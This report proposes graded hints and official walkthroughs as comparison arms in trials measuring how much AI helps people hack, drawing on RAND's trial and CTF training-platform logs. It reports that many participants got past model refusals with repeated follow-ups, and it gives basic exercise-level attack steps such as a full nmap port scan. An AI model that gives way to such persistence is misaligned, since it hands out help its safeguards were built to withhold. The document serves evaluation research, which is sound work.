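# Graded Hints and Official Walkthroughs as Comparison Treatments in Trials of AI Help for Hacking

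## Hacking trials and their control groups

Trials of AI help for hacking measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do when they try to break into computers. Governments and AI companies consult these trials when deciding how freely a model should be available. The trials usually compare people who have AI with people who do not, but the difference between the two groups has no familiar scale. One proposed remedy is to add groups that get prepared hints instead of AI, with each group given more of the solution than the last. Researchers could then say what level of hints the AI's help is equivalent to.

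Researchers cannot ask volunteers to attack a real hospital or bank, so they commonly use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks instead. In these security exercises, participants break into a system built for that purpose and prove they succeeded by submitting the flag, a short string of text hidden where only a successful attacker can read it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of difficulty, from picoCTF, a contest for school pupils, through university events such as CSAW, to the expert contest at DEF CON. Longer exercises join several stages into one attack, so that a password found early on might open the next machine.

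Flags make scoring easy but trials less realistic. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Automation* that a professional tester on a real network has no flag to look for and must judge which leads are worth following, when the evidence is good enough to report, and which targets are authorised.

Simply comparing hackers who use AI with hackers who don't would be misleading. At the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 finishers used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. An agent runs commands and does the work itself, whereas a chatbot only answers and leaves the work to the person. The agents may well have helped, but most of the people using them were already strong, so the rankings can't show how much of their success was due to the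 agents.

A randomised controlled trial avoids this by assigning AI access at random. Each group of participants under the same conditions is an arm, and the arm without AI is the control. In large enough arms, skill and motivation are spread about evenly, so any sizeable difference in results is probably due to the AI. This holds only while the arms differ in the way the researchers intended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the ways this can fail in AI trials, including control participants secretly using a model and a provider updating the model halfway through.

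Uplift is the change in performance that AI access causes, measured against a stated comparison group. The change can be zero or negative, although the word suggests improvement. Organizations also use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI institute uses it for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks. It also finds that OpenAI rarely uses the word and applies it to differences between model versions.

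### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned one of the larger hacking trials from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three attack chains, which are multi-stage exercises covering network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers divided participants by skill into novices and people with a technical background.

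On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5 points. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. The estimated effects on finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although these differences were also not significant. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-ups to get past them.

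The trial is now outdated as a measure of AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and reports a retest in which newer agents solved every task in under an hour. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. But the trial's design, which compares AI with no AI, is still the normal one, and its results are still difficult to interpret.

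### What 18 points leaves open

Take an official who has to decide whether a model with this result needs tighter safeguards. Is 18 points a lot?

The importance of an 18-point gap in completion rates depends on the two rates behind it. If 2 per cent of novices finish without AI and 20 per cent finish with it, the AI has multiplied the number of successful novices by ten. A rise from 40 to 58 per cent multiplies that number by less than one and a half. A rise from 80 to 98 per cent removes nine in ten of the remaining failures but probably changes little about who is dangerous.

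One could instead report a ratio. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, and give a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. The 18-point difference would be a ratio of 10 if 2 per cent of the controls finished, but only 1.45 if 40 per cent did. When no control finishes, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the task cannot be done without help. In a small control arm, however, zero successes can be bad luck, and then one lucky finisher in the AI arm is enough to make the ratio infinite.

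Ratios can also confuse readers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which its headline describes as 4.16 times more accurate. Dividing 17 by 5 gives about 3.4. The larger figure appears to be an odds ratio (the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without), which is how the paper labels its confidence interval. A reader could therefore see the same result given as 12 percentage points, 3.4 times or 4.16 times.

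The result is also subject to sampling error. With 157 people in two equal arms and completion rates near one half, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 16 points either way when novices and technical participants are pooled. For novices alone, at the same rates, it would be wider. The official should probably read "18 points" as anything from no effect to a large one.

A bigger trial would shrink that margin, but it would not change the effect of task choice, which may matter more. If almost nobody finishes a chain, as with RAND's harder ones, uplift comes out near zero however useful the AI was along the way. Uplift is also near zero if everybody finishes. A trial that Yu and colleagues reported in November 2026 shows how much the result can depend on the task measured. They recruited 40 people, matched them in 20 pairs by experience, gave one of each pair a coding agent, and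 let everyone attack the same simulated company network for eight hours. All 40 got a foothold in the outer zone, which faces the internet, so uplift on that task was zero. But 13 of the 20 people with AI went on to obtain a finding on an internal machine, against 3 of the 20 without, an uplift of 50 percentage points.

### What the control group had

Uplift is measured against a control condition, and control conditions vary a great deal. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 who had run, or were running, uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, software and other fields. Some of the studies limited their controls to basic internet search or to tools without AI, while others gave controls access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee said that "it's always relative to something" and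 gave the example of studies of AI coding assistants. Programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so the effect of Copilot is the difference it makes compared with autocomplete.

Definitions of uplift often specify the ordinary alternative to which AI should be compared. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that measures AI "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". This is sensible, but how much internet search helps depends on the task. If the task is old and players have posted their solutions, a control participant who searches well may find the whole answer, and the AI will look nearly useless by comparison. If the task is new, as all 17 were in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, searching gives general background and the AI looks much better.

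Even keeping such a control arm free of AI takes some effort. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial, where a patient in the control group usually has no way of getting the drug. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners, fully specifies its internet-only control. The control group worked on laptops provided by the study and could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI models on both the device and the network.

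Most hacking studies have used looser controls or compared something else. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a study by Meta, the same people hacked for one hour without AI and then, on a different challenge, for one hour with it. Using each person as their own control accounts for differences in skill, but the AI hour always comes second, after an hour of practice. Yu and colleagues barred their control arm from using any AI language model. RAND's summary of its trial describes the control groups as being "without AI access", which could mean anything from a bare terminal to the entire internet except chatbots. How to interpret the 18 points depends on which resources those groups had.

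Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners called for conventions, asking that studies specify which earlier tool or workflow the AI displaces and, where feasible, that there be standard bundles of control conditions for common settings. They also distinguish controls from baselines, which people tend to confuse. A control is the comparison group within a study, used to show what the AI caused. A baseline is a reference point for judging whether an effect is large, across studies or over time.

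Shared conventions would help a good deal, because two trials with the same control bundle measure gains from the same baseline. If the tasks are also alike, an 18-point gain in one trial can be compared with a 12-point gain in another. But a common baseline would do little to answer the official's question, because it doesn't show what kind of help would raise scores by 18 points.

### Adding arms with known help

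For that, the trial needs a second kind of help whose content everyone can inspect. The proposal is to give one or more extra arms a reference treatment, which is non-AI help that the researchers write in advance and keep the same for everyone in the arm. CTF tasks suit this well because whoever creates a task has to know how to solve it and can write the solution down.

A hint is information that moves a person towards the solution without doing the task for them. Teachers and designers of tutoring software have long sorted hints by how much they reveal. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) distinguishes strategic hints about how to approach a problem, next-step hints about what to do now, and "bottom-out" hints that give the answer.

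A hint ladder is a fixed series of hints for one task or stage, each revealing more than the last. Suppose the task is to attack a web shop whose search box passes whatever the visitor types straight into a database query. The first hint might be to look more closely at the search box, the next might identify the weakness as SQL injection, and another might list the steps of the attack in order. A person's hint level is how far up the ladder they have gone, with 0 meaning no hint.

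The official walkthrough gives the most help. It is the task author's own step-by-step solution, including the commands. Someone who has it still needs to carry out the steps, and a beginner may fail to do so.

Invented numbers show how these comparisons help interpret the 18 points. Suppose 20 per cent of novices finish with no help, 38 per cent with AI, 24 per cent when told where to look, 40 per cent when told the name of the weakness, and 90 per cent with the walkthrough. The AI then helped slightly less than being told the name of the weakness, a comparison a security manager can picture. If only 42 per cent finish with the walkthrough, the same 18 points mean that the AI helped novices nearly as much as the full solution, and that the main obstacle for most of them was carrying out the attack.

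The walkthrough arm would be most useful on the harder chains, where RAND's trial was least informative. When almost nobody finishes a chain with or without AI, the AI may have given poor help, or the chain may be too long for a novice to complete in eight hours even when given the commands. In the second case, the trial could never have detected good help. Researchers would need a walkthrough arm to distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same result when AI is compared only with no AI.

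Another possible comparison is to run the AI alone on the same tasks, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend to see whether the person adds anything. Yu and colleagues did this, and their agent alone scored 76, above the average of 65.95 for people who had it as a helper, though it never reached an internal machine. This comparison is useful, particularly now that agents are strong, but it measures the AI's ability and doesn't show how much help the person received.

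It takes less work to read the transcripts and grade the AI's replies as if they were hints. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) comes close to this. It coded the AI tutor's last reply in 379 conversations with security students. Of these replies, 46.4 per cent gave direction, 26.9 per cent gave scaffolding (support for the student's own reasoning), and 14.5 per cent gave the solution away. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a reply that closely resembles a hint. A player at a 2026 contest was stuck because the task accepted only printable characters. The AI named this type of restriction and pointed to the relevant encoding method, without producing the flag. On the ladder above, that reply would sit around the rung that names the weakness.

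Comparing AI help with hints is therefore natural, but grading the AI's replies shows only what it revealed, while a trial measures what people could then do. Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context from the human players were often the main bottleneck, more than the model's reasoning. Participants in a trial arm could therefore receive excellent hints from the AI and still finish nothing. Putting AI help on the same scale as hints requires giving hints to comparable people, on the same task and under the same time limit, and counting how many finish.

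Using hints and walkthroughs as comparison treatments remains a proposal. As of early December 2026, no published hacking trial appears to have a hint arm or a walkthrough arm. The parts exist separately in randomised trials of AI access, CTF tasks with written solutions, and training platforms such as KYPO, from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, where learners can take hints or open the full solution when they get stuck. The scale also depends on the assumption that people who get more of the solution finish more often, and training platforms are so far the main place to look for evidence on this.

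## What training platforms have found about hints and solutions

Security training platforms have recorded for about ten years who takes a hint, when, and whether they go on to solve the task. Much of the published analysis comes from the group at Masaryk University that built KYPO, a cyber range where people can practise attacks on virtual computers and networks without harming anyone.

### How a KYPO exercise runs

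A learner opens KYPO in a web browser and gets a sandbox, a private copy of the practice network that other learners can't disturb. *KYPO Cyber Range*, by Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, describes how an exercise's designer sets the tasks, the time limits, the hints and the penalty for taking a hint. The learner works through the stages, which KYPO's developers call "levels", in order and reaches the next one by submitting the right flag or skipping the current stage.

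*Gathering Insights from Teenagers' Hacking Experience with Authentic Cybersecurity Tools* (Švábenský and Vykopal, 2018) describes one such exercise, *Photo Hunter*, in which a photographer is blackmailing a celebrity and the player has to find out whether the photographs exist. In the first stage, the player finds the address of the blackmailer's server in an email header and scans the server for open ports. In the second, the player works out that the server runs a WordPress website, scans the site for weaknesses and finds an SQL injection vulnerability. In the third, the player exploits the vulnerability and discovers a second server, where the photographs are stored. In the last stage, the player uses a program to try a long list of likely passwords on that server until one works, and finds that it contains funny pictures of pigs.

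KYPO's developers revised its hints after 260 people had played an early prototype. Vykopal and Barták (2016) report in *On the Design of Security Games* that learners hesitated to take hints because they could not tell whether a hint would help. The developers therefore gave each hint a short label, such as "what tool to use", and let players take the hints in any order. They also added a step-by-step solution to every stage.

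*Process Mining Analysis of Puzzle-Based Cybersecurity Training* (2022) lists the events that KYPO records regardless of the exercise's content: starting the training, submitting a right or wrong flag, taking a hint, and viewing the solution. In a sample log from Vykopal and Barták, a participant enters the first stage at 8:00, submits a wrong flag at 8:05, takes a hint at 8:07, and submits the right flag at 8:15. The log doesn't show whether the participant needed the hint or was about to find the answer anyway.

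Later versions of KYPO also record every command that a learner types, so researchers can at least check whether the learner tried what the hint suggested. *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024) describes another range that deducts points for hints and logs the hints used, the flags attempted and the time each challenge took.

### What people did after opening a hint or a solution

Vykopal and Barták tested the new hints and solutions on 21 students, IT staff, researchers and security experts from several European countries. Players rated the stages' difficulty from 1.6 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. When they took at least one hint on a stage, they completed it 77 per cent of the time. They used the freedom to take hints in any order in 28 per cent of cases.

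The results for full solutions were worse than the developers expected. Players opened a solution 28 times. They then submitted the correct flag in 17 cases and skipped the stage in the other 11, about 40 per cent, despite having the complete instructions. Vykopal and Barták suggest that some players were frustrated and only wanted to get to the next stage.

If the 28 cases are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for completion after opening a solution runs from about 42 to 76 per cent. This interval is too narrow, because at most 21 people produced the 28 cases, and a player who skipped once was probably more likely to skip again. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that everyone with a walkthrough will finish.

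The players also filled in questionnaires, but their answers about hints did not match the logs, even after the researchers double-checked. Vykopal and Barták concluded that the answers "neither confirm nor disprove the benefit" of the hints and solutions.

### Who asks for help

Švábenský and Vykopal gave 28 teenagers, nearly all of them 13 or 14 years old, 90 minutes to work on *Photo Hunter* at a university open event. Only seven opened a solution, even though the exercise was meant for undergraduates and professionals and half of the teenagers had never used Linux. Others refused to open one, or limited their hints, because using help lowered their scores, although there was no competition and the points had almost no significance. Švábenský and Vykopal recommended dropping the penalty outside competitions.

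Three players took a hint within ten seconds of starting, before they could have read the task. A trial that only counted hints would treat them the same as someone who took the same hint after an hour of work.

The three lowest scorers opened most or all of the solutions, and the three highest scorers opened none. Ability probably explains part of this difference, but KYPO also deducts points for opening a solution, so people who open many of them will have low scores whatever their ability. The log also omits a lot of help that players got in person from three facilitators, who walked around the room and knew the common pitfalls from earlier sessions, so a teenager with no logged hints may have had more help than one with three.

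Older students in a setting without grades seem to have used solutions more. *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* (Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues, 2024) uses logs from 244 people who did one of 12 KYPO exercises between May 2020 and May 2022. Most were university students, with some professionals and senior high school pupils, and a session usually lasted two or three hours. On average, they opened the solution to a quarter of their tasks. At least half opened one or more solutions, 37 per cent opened one in the first half of the exercise, and 28 per cent opened solutions to two tasks in a row. The quickest person to open a solution did so two seconds after starting the task.

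Only a quarter of the teenagers opened any solution. The difference is consistent with penalties discouraging people from opening solutions, but the two groups also differed in age, exercises and session length, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### How long a hint takes to work

The best data on delay come from *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020), which studied two homework assignments in a security course at a university in Singapore. The assignments ran on a different platform, CTFd, a popular open-source system for hosting CTF tasks. Of the 120 students on the course, 37 agreed to take part, and only two of those who filled in the opening survey had played a CTF before. The first assignment had eight tasks and stayed open for 26 days. The second had 15 tasks and stayed open for 24 days. Most of the tasks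 came with free hints.

For each hint that students used more than ten times, the researchers plotted the time between opening the hint and submitting the right flag. The median was under an hour for only 7 of the 19 hints, and for some it was a day or more. The shortest median, one minute, was for a practice task whose hint explained how to display and use hints.

The delays between opening a hint and solving the task are weak evidence that most of the hints were bad, because they are measured in calendar time. A student who opened a hint on Tuesday evening, went to a lecture on Wednesday and solved the task that night would show a delay of about a day, however useful the hint was. CTFd did not log when a student opened a task, so the researchers couldn't easily work out how long anyone had spent on it. The students were lukewarm about the hints. Of the 16 who answered the survey afterwards,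 three found them much or very much useful, eight moderately useful, and five slightly useful or not useful at all.

The figures are also biased in the opposite direction. The delay between a hint and a correct flag can be measured only for people who eventually submitted that flag. Leaving out those who took the hint and never solved the task makes a weak hint seem to work faster than it did. Few students may have been left out here, since they had nearly a month and the median student got full marks, not counting the optional bonus tasks. A one-day trial could leave out many more.

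Some of the short delays may also have come from students sharing flags rather than from hints. On one pair of linked tasks, the researchers found seven solves that took between 9 and 53 seconds, although they estimated that an expert making no mistakes would need 75 seconds. Six students solved tasks without downloading the files they were supposed to analyse. When the instructors questioned students with suspicious records, three confessed to using flags that other students had shared.

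### Why the logs don't give the effect of a hint

In all of these studies, participants chose whether to take a hint, and people who take hints are mostly already stuck. Even with excellent hints, they would have finished less often than those who took none.

Suppose 100 novices reach a stage. Half find it manageable, and 90 per cent of them finish without a hint. The other half get stuck and all take a hint, which raises their completion rate from 20 to 50 per cent. In the log, 50 per cent of the people who took the hint finished, compared with 90 per cent of those who didn't. The hint appears to lower completion by 40 percentage points, although it raised completion by 30 points among the people who used it.

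If a researcher instead assigned the hint at random, and the hint did nothing for those who find the stage manageable, 70 per cent of the group with the hint would finish, compared with 55 per cent of the group without it. A trial needs this 15-point difference, which nobody could calculate from the log.

The 77 per cent that Vykopal and Barták found therefore can't be read as a success rate for hints. Comparing it with the completion rate for stages where nobody took a hint wouldn't fix this, because people presumably take more hints on harder stages. Comparing each player's own results across stages has the same problem.

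The bias can also make hints look better than they are. A player who has lost interest may quit without opening a hint, while a determined player may open one and carry on. Hint use is then partly a sign of persistence, and persistent players finish more often.

#### Trying to correct for it

Researchers in other subjects have tried to remove this bias with statistics. The most careful attempt among these sources is *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (Sales and Pane, 2018). It uses records from a large RAND trial in which some American schools taught algebra with a computerised tutor and others did not. The tutor's hints work much like a hint ladder. Most problems have several hints, a student who is still stuck can ask for the next, and the last one shows the complete solution.

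Sales and Pane studied 2,108 high school students who had the tutor. To separate a preference for hints from difficulty with algebra, they counted only problems on which a student had asked for a hint or made a mistake. Heavy users were the roughly 30 per cent of students who had asked for hints on more than about 60 per cent of these problems. Sales and Pane then compared them with lighter users in the same school who had similar backgrounds and similar scores on an earlier test.

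Heavy hint users did worse on the final algebra test, by 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on how the researchers weighted the comparisons. We can attribute these lower scores to heavy hint use only if the matching captured every relevant difference between the students, and an earlier test score is an imperfect measure of how easily someone learns algebra. Sales and Pane found that if the matching missed a difference as important as the earlier test score, the true effect could be zero or even positive.

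They also tried a method that uses data from the schools without the tutor. It estimates how much students gained from having the tutor, and whether students inclined to ask for hints gained more or less than the rest. It gave a 75 per cent probability that the hint-seekers gained more. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns the effect of taking hints and the other concerns which students benefit more from the tutor. But someone who read only one of the analyses could get the wrong idea about hints, even with far more data than any of the security studies had.

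Sales and Pane describe a 1995 study by Anderson and colleagues that randomly assigned students to versions of a software tutor with different kinds of feedback. Students who could ask for hints finished the lesson faster, but the study could not detect any effect on how much they learned. The result on speed is more relevant to a trial of hacking help, because such a trial measures what people can get done with help, not what they remember later.

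Goldin and colleagues (2012), whom Sales and Pane also summarise, estimated the effect of hints by position. They found that, on average, the first two hints on a problem had a negative effect on students' later performance, while the final hint had a positive one. If hints affected completion in the same way, completion rates would fall before they rose as hints became more detailed. However, Goldin and colleagues did not assign the hints at random, and they measured how students did on later work. Their finding is a reason to check that each hint on a ladder helps more than the one before, but it doesn't show that ladders fail.

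#### The newest security data

The largest recent study in security, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), has the same limitation. It followed 309 students through a semester-long course on pwn.college, a training platform run from Arizona State University. The students could ask an AI tutor for help with their CTF tasks, and they sent it 142,526 messages in spring 2025. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It was instructed to guide students with questions and had no access to the solutions.

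The researchers sorted the conversations into three styles. In short conversations, the student sent no more than three messages. In longer "proactive" conversations, the student asked focused questions, while in longer "reactive" ones the student mostly pasted in code and errors and waited for the tutor to explain. Students completed the task in 94.6 per cent of short conversations, 90.7 per cent of proactive ones and 87.5 per cent of reactive ones. The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from under one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last, though it was not statistically significant within any single module.

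The researchers think short conversations did well because those students arrived with one specific question, while the others arrived with a problem they could not solve. They say that they cannot separate correlation from causation, and that ethical constraints kept them from giving the tutor to some students and denying it to others. Concluding from this result that less help is better would repeat the earlier mistake.

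The share of participants using the tutor also fell, from between 83 and 90 per cent in each of the first six modules to 59 per cent in the last and most advanced one. In the survey, 57 per cent said they had stopped using it or cut back, and the most common reason they gave was that it was bad at harder challenges. The tutor's results on the hardest material therefore come from the people who were still using it.

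#### Using help to predict failure

Opening a solution can still be a useful sign that a student is struggling, even if it is weak evidence of what solutions do. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (Vykopal, Seda and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the KYPO platform that picks an easier or harder variant of the next task for each student. It estimates the student's performance from a preliminary quiz and from whether, in earlier tasks, the student used the expected commands, gave the right answer, finished in time and opened the solution. A student who finishes a task after opening the solution gets a lower estimate than one who finishes without it.

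They tried this with 114 students and report that the students completed more tasks than in ordinary training. The result supports the hint scale only indirectly, because an easier variant of a task is not a hint. It does suggest that completion on this platform depends on how difficult the tasks are.

Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues trained classifiers to detect students who were likely to fail. A classifier is a program that learns from past logs to sort students into groups. The researchers used data from the 244 KYPO participants and another 69 students on EDURange, an American platform that teaches command-line skills. On the KYPO data, their best classifier correctly identified 87 per cent of the unsuccessful students and 90 per cent of the successful ones. With 63 unsuccessful and 181 successful students, that comes to about 55 correct warnings and 18 false alarms.

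Part of this accuracy comes from how the study defined success. A KYPO student counted as successful only if they submitted every correct answer and opened the solutions to no more than half the tasks. The classifier also used the number of solutions each student had opened as an input, so it was partly predicting success from data used to define success.

EDURange is a cleaner test because it has no solutions to open. There the same kind of classifier correctly identified 90 per cent of the unsuccessful students but only 74 per cent of the successful ones. Only 14 of the 69 students were unsuccessful, so the 90 per cent figure is based on very few people. Still, it seems that a student's commands alone are often enough to tell that they are in trouble. The classifier's results don't show what would have happened if the student had got a hint at that moment.

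### What a trial designer can use

The logs show how people behave when help is available, but not how much a hint helps. A trial has to plan for that behaviour.

#### Many people won't take the help

If a trial only offers the walkthrough, the results will depend heavily on how many people open it. Suppose the walkthrough raises completion by 40 percentage points among those who open it, and a quarter of the arm does, as with the teenagers. Completion will then be only 10 percentage points higher than in an arm with no walkthrough. A reader who mistook that for the effect of the full solution would set the top of the scale far too low, and a moderately helpful AI would look as good as a walkthrough. Deducting points for hints would probably make this problem worse, although it may have other uses.

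On pwn.college, only 3.5 per cent of the messages to the AI tutor asked for the solution. The tutor usually refused, and students probably learned that quickly, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have taken a solution if one had been freely available.

#### A walkthrough doesn't guarantee completion

In Vykopal and Barták's study, opening the solution led to completion in 17 of 28 cases, which suggests that some participants in a trial may not finish even with a full walkthrough. But the 61 per cent rate is a poor forecast for any particular trial. The people who opened those solutions were already stuck and had little at stake in finishing. An arm given the walkthrough from the start would also include people who could have finished without it, and paying participants to finish might discourage them from skipping. The completion rate would probably be higher than 61 per cent on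 a short task, but it could easily be lower on a chain of attacks that takes most of a day.

It matters how participants fail. Someone who follows the walkthrough for six hours and runs out of time has shown that the attack takes longer than the trial allows, while someone who gives up after two pages has shown something about motivation, and perhaps about how readable the walkthrough is. If the results record only that neither finished, nobody can tell whether the task was too hard for novices or too dull. KYPO's logs already record skipped and unfinished stages separately, and a trial could do the same.

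#### Completion has to mean something

In the KYPO data of Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues, a correct answer counted even if the student had taken it from the provided solution. That rule is reasonable in teaching, where the aim is to keep people moving. In a trial, it would make completion an invalid measure for the walkthrough arm, because participants could copy the flag from the last page without carrying out the attack.

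Giving each participant a different flag prevents this and makes sharing easier to spot, but some people still try. The Singapore researchers mention an earlier contest that generated separate versions of a task for different players, where 14 per cent of teams submitted someone else's flag at least once. That contest lasted 12 days, and sharing should be easier to prevent in a supervised session of a few hours.

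#### What to record

The platform should record when each person opens a task, so that researchers can tell how long they struggled before taking a hint. It should also record commands and breaks, to show how much of a three-hour delay was spent working. People who take a hint and never finish must stay in the analysis, recorded as not having solved the task when time ran out.

Asking participants what help they used is no substitute for logging it. On pwn.college, 16 of the 309 participants said in the survey that they had never used the AI tutor, although the logs contained their conversations with it. Help from people is harder to log. Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues could not always stop students from asking a neighbour, and their logs record a task solved that way as an ordinary success. If supervisors are allowed to help participants, as the facilitators helped the teenagers, someone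 will have to write down what they say.

#### Hints of the same rank can differ a lot

Sleep and lectures can't explain all the differences between hints in Singapore. One hint that worked well told students that they needed to view an image file to get the flag, and all seven students who gave feedback on that task found its hints useful to some degree. On other tasks, students had read the hints and were still stuck long afterwards. Vykopal and colleagues warn that a student can open a hint that contains only what they have already worked out, and they advise having teaching assistants test hints before the exercise begins. In a trial, "as good as the second hint" could therefore describe a great deal of help on one task and almost none on another, depending on who wrote the hints and how carefully they tested them.

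## Writing a hint ladder from an official walkthrough

A trial's hint levels are comparable across tasks only if the hint writers decide beforehand what each level must contain. They start from the official walkthrough, split the attack into the decisions a solver must make, and identify what each decision requires. They then write one hint per level, check that each level contains the one below, and try the hints on people who have never seen the task. Designers of exercises and tutoring software already take most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in a hacking trial.

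### From commands to decisions

Walkthroughs go out of date, so hint writers should first run the walkthrough on a fresh copy of the task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level CTF tasks for testing AI agents, and includes a script that solves each one because many challenges in circulation can't be set up or solved. Cloud services change especially fast. *Thunder CTF* (Springer and Feng, 2021) presents six exercises in attacking badly configured Google Cloud projects. Springer and Feng warn that the attack in the last exercise could stop working if a web request required one more header.

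A walkthrough lists what to type, often without the reasoning. In one Thunder CTF exercise, the player downloads some files, looks through a code repository, switches it to an older version, and recovers a key that opens another machine. Switching versions takes one short command. The hard part is realising that a key deleted from the current files may survive in the repository's history. A writer who turns each command into a hint could easily produce several hints about syntax and none about why the player should check the history.

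To find the decisions, the writer can stop at each command and ask what a solver would need to know or guess to type it. Several commands may follow from one decision, and a single command can depend on two. Finding the decisions takes practice. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes a course in which university students designed KYPO exercises. The students often struggled to divide an attack into stages, and many of their problems recurred every semester.

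### What each level contains

Someone who is stuck on a decision may not understand the goal, may be looking in the wrong place, may not know which tool to use or how to use it, or may only lack the exact command. Four levels of hint can cover these problems. Level 1 clarifies the goal and the place to look, which can share a level because the task description usually gives one of them already. Level 2 names the tool or technique, such as SQL injection in the web shop example. Level 3 explains how to use it on this target. Level 4 is the walkthrough, with the exact steps.

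KYPO's own ladders are shorter. *Visual Feedback for Players of Multi-Level Capture the Flag Games* (Ošlejšek, Rusňák and colleagues, 2019) includes a screenshot of a stage in which the player has to scan a web server and submit the number of its highest open port. The first hint, labelled "What tool to use", is "Use nmap". The second is labelled "How to use the tool", and after that the player can open the full solution. This stage is a convenient example because it involves only one decision and port scanning is a routine job for network administrators.

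In the ladder below, the task and the level 2 advice to use nmap come from KYPO. The rest of the wording is invented, and the address belongs to a block reserved for documentation.

| Level | What it adds | Text for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Scan the HTTP server. The flag is the number of the highest open port. |
| 1 | Goal and place | A server accepts connections at numbered ports, from 1 to 65535. The HTTP server is the machine at 192.0.2.10. Find out which of its ports are open. Your answer will be a single number. |
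| 2 | Tool | Use nmap. It is a program on your machine that checks which ports are open. |
| 3 | Use of the tool | In the terminal, type nmap, then any options, then the server's address. Without options, nmap checks only 1,000 common ports. You need the option that makes it check all of them. |
| 4 | Exact steps | Type `nmap -p- 192.0.2.10` and press Enter. When the scan finishes, look for the lines marked "open". Submit the highest port number among them. |

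A participant at level 3 gets the text of levels 1, 2 and 3 together. This is the simplest way to make sure each level contains the one below. By contrast, players could open KYPO's redesigned hints in any order, so a player could learn how to use a tool without having read why it was relevant.

Level 1 may be worth writing even if it looks obvious. The first stage of *Photo Hunter* also had a port number as its flag, and Švábenský and Vykopal report that 13 of their 28 teenagers submitted something that wasn't a port number. They put this down to a lack of knowledge, and the facilitators noticed that many players hadn't read the instructions properly. A hint that restates the goal could help with either problem.

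Nine of the teenagers also typed their machine's login details into the box for flags. The platform confused them, and a trial should explain it to every participant before timing begins. Otherwise people in the hint arms might do better partly because someone had explained the form to them. The Singapore homework that Vykopal and colleagues studied included optional practice tasks on the flag format and on opening hints, which would suit a trial well.

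How much level 3 helps depends on which port is the highest open one, and participants can't tell that from the task description or the hints. If it is 8080, nmap finds it with the default settings, and level 2 is enough for anyone who can run the program. If it is 47000, the default scan misses it and shows a lower port as the highest, which gives the participant a plausible but wrong answer. In that case, the remark about the 1,000 common ports is the most valuable part of the ladder.

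### Other designs

The most finely graded ladder in security training comes from a platform for teaching programmers to write secure code. Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Awareness Platform with Virtual Coach and Automated Challenge Assessment*, describe how players repair faulty C and C++ programs while an automated coach gives them hints. One of its ladders has six levels and concerns undefined behaviour, which is code whose result the rules of the language leave open:

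1. Links to background reading.
2. A general remark that the compiler may assume the code contains no undefined behaviour.
3. Advice to look at the variable `i`.
4. A link to a secure coding guideline.
5. Advice to check the bounds of the variable `Values`.
6. An explanation that the compiler removes the check `i<4`, because it assumes that the program never goes outside those bounds.

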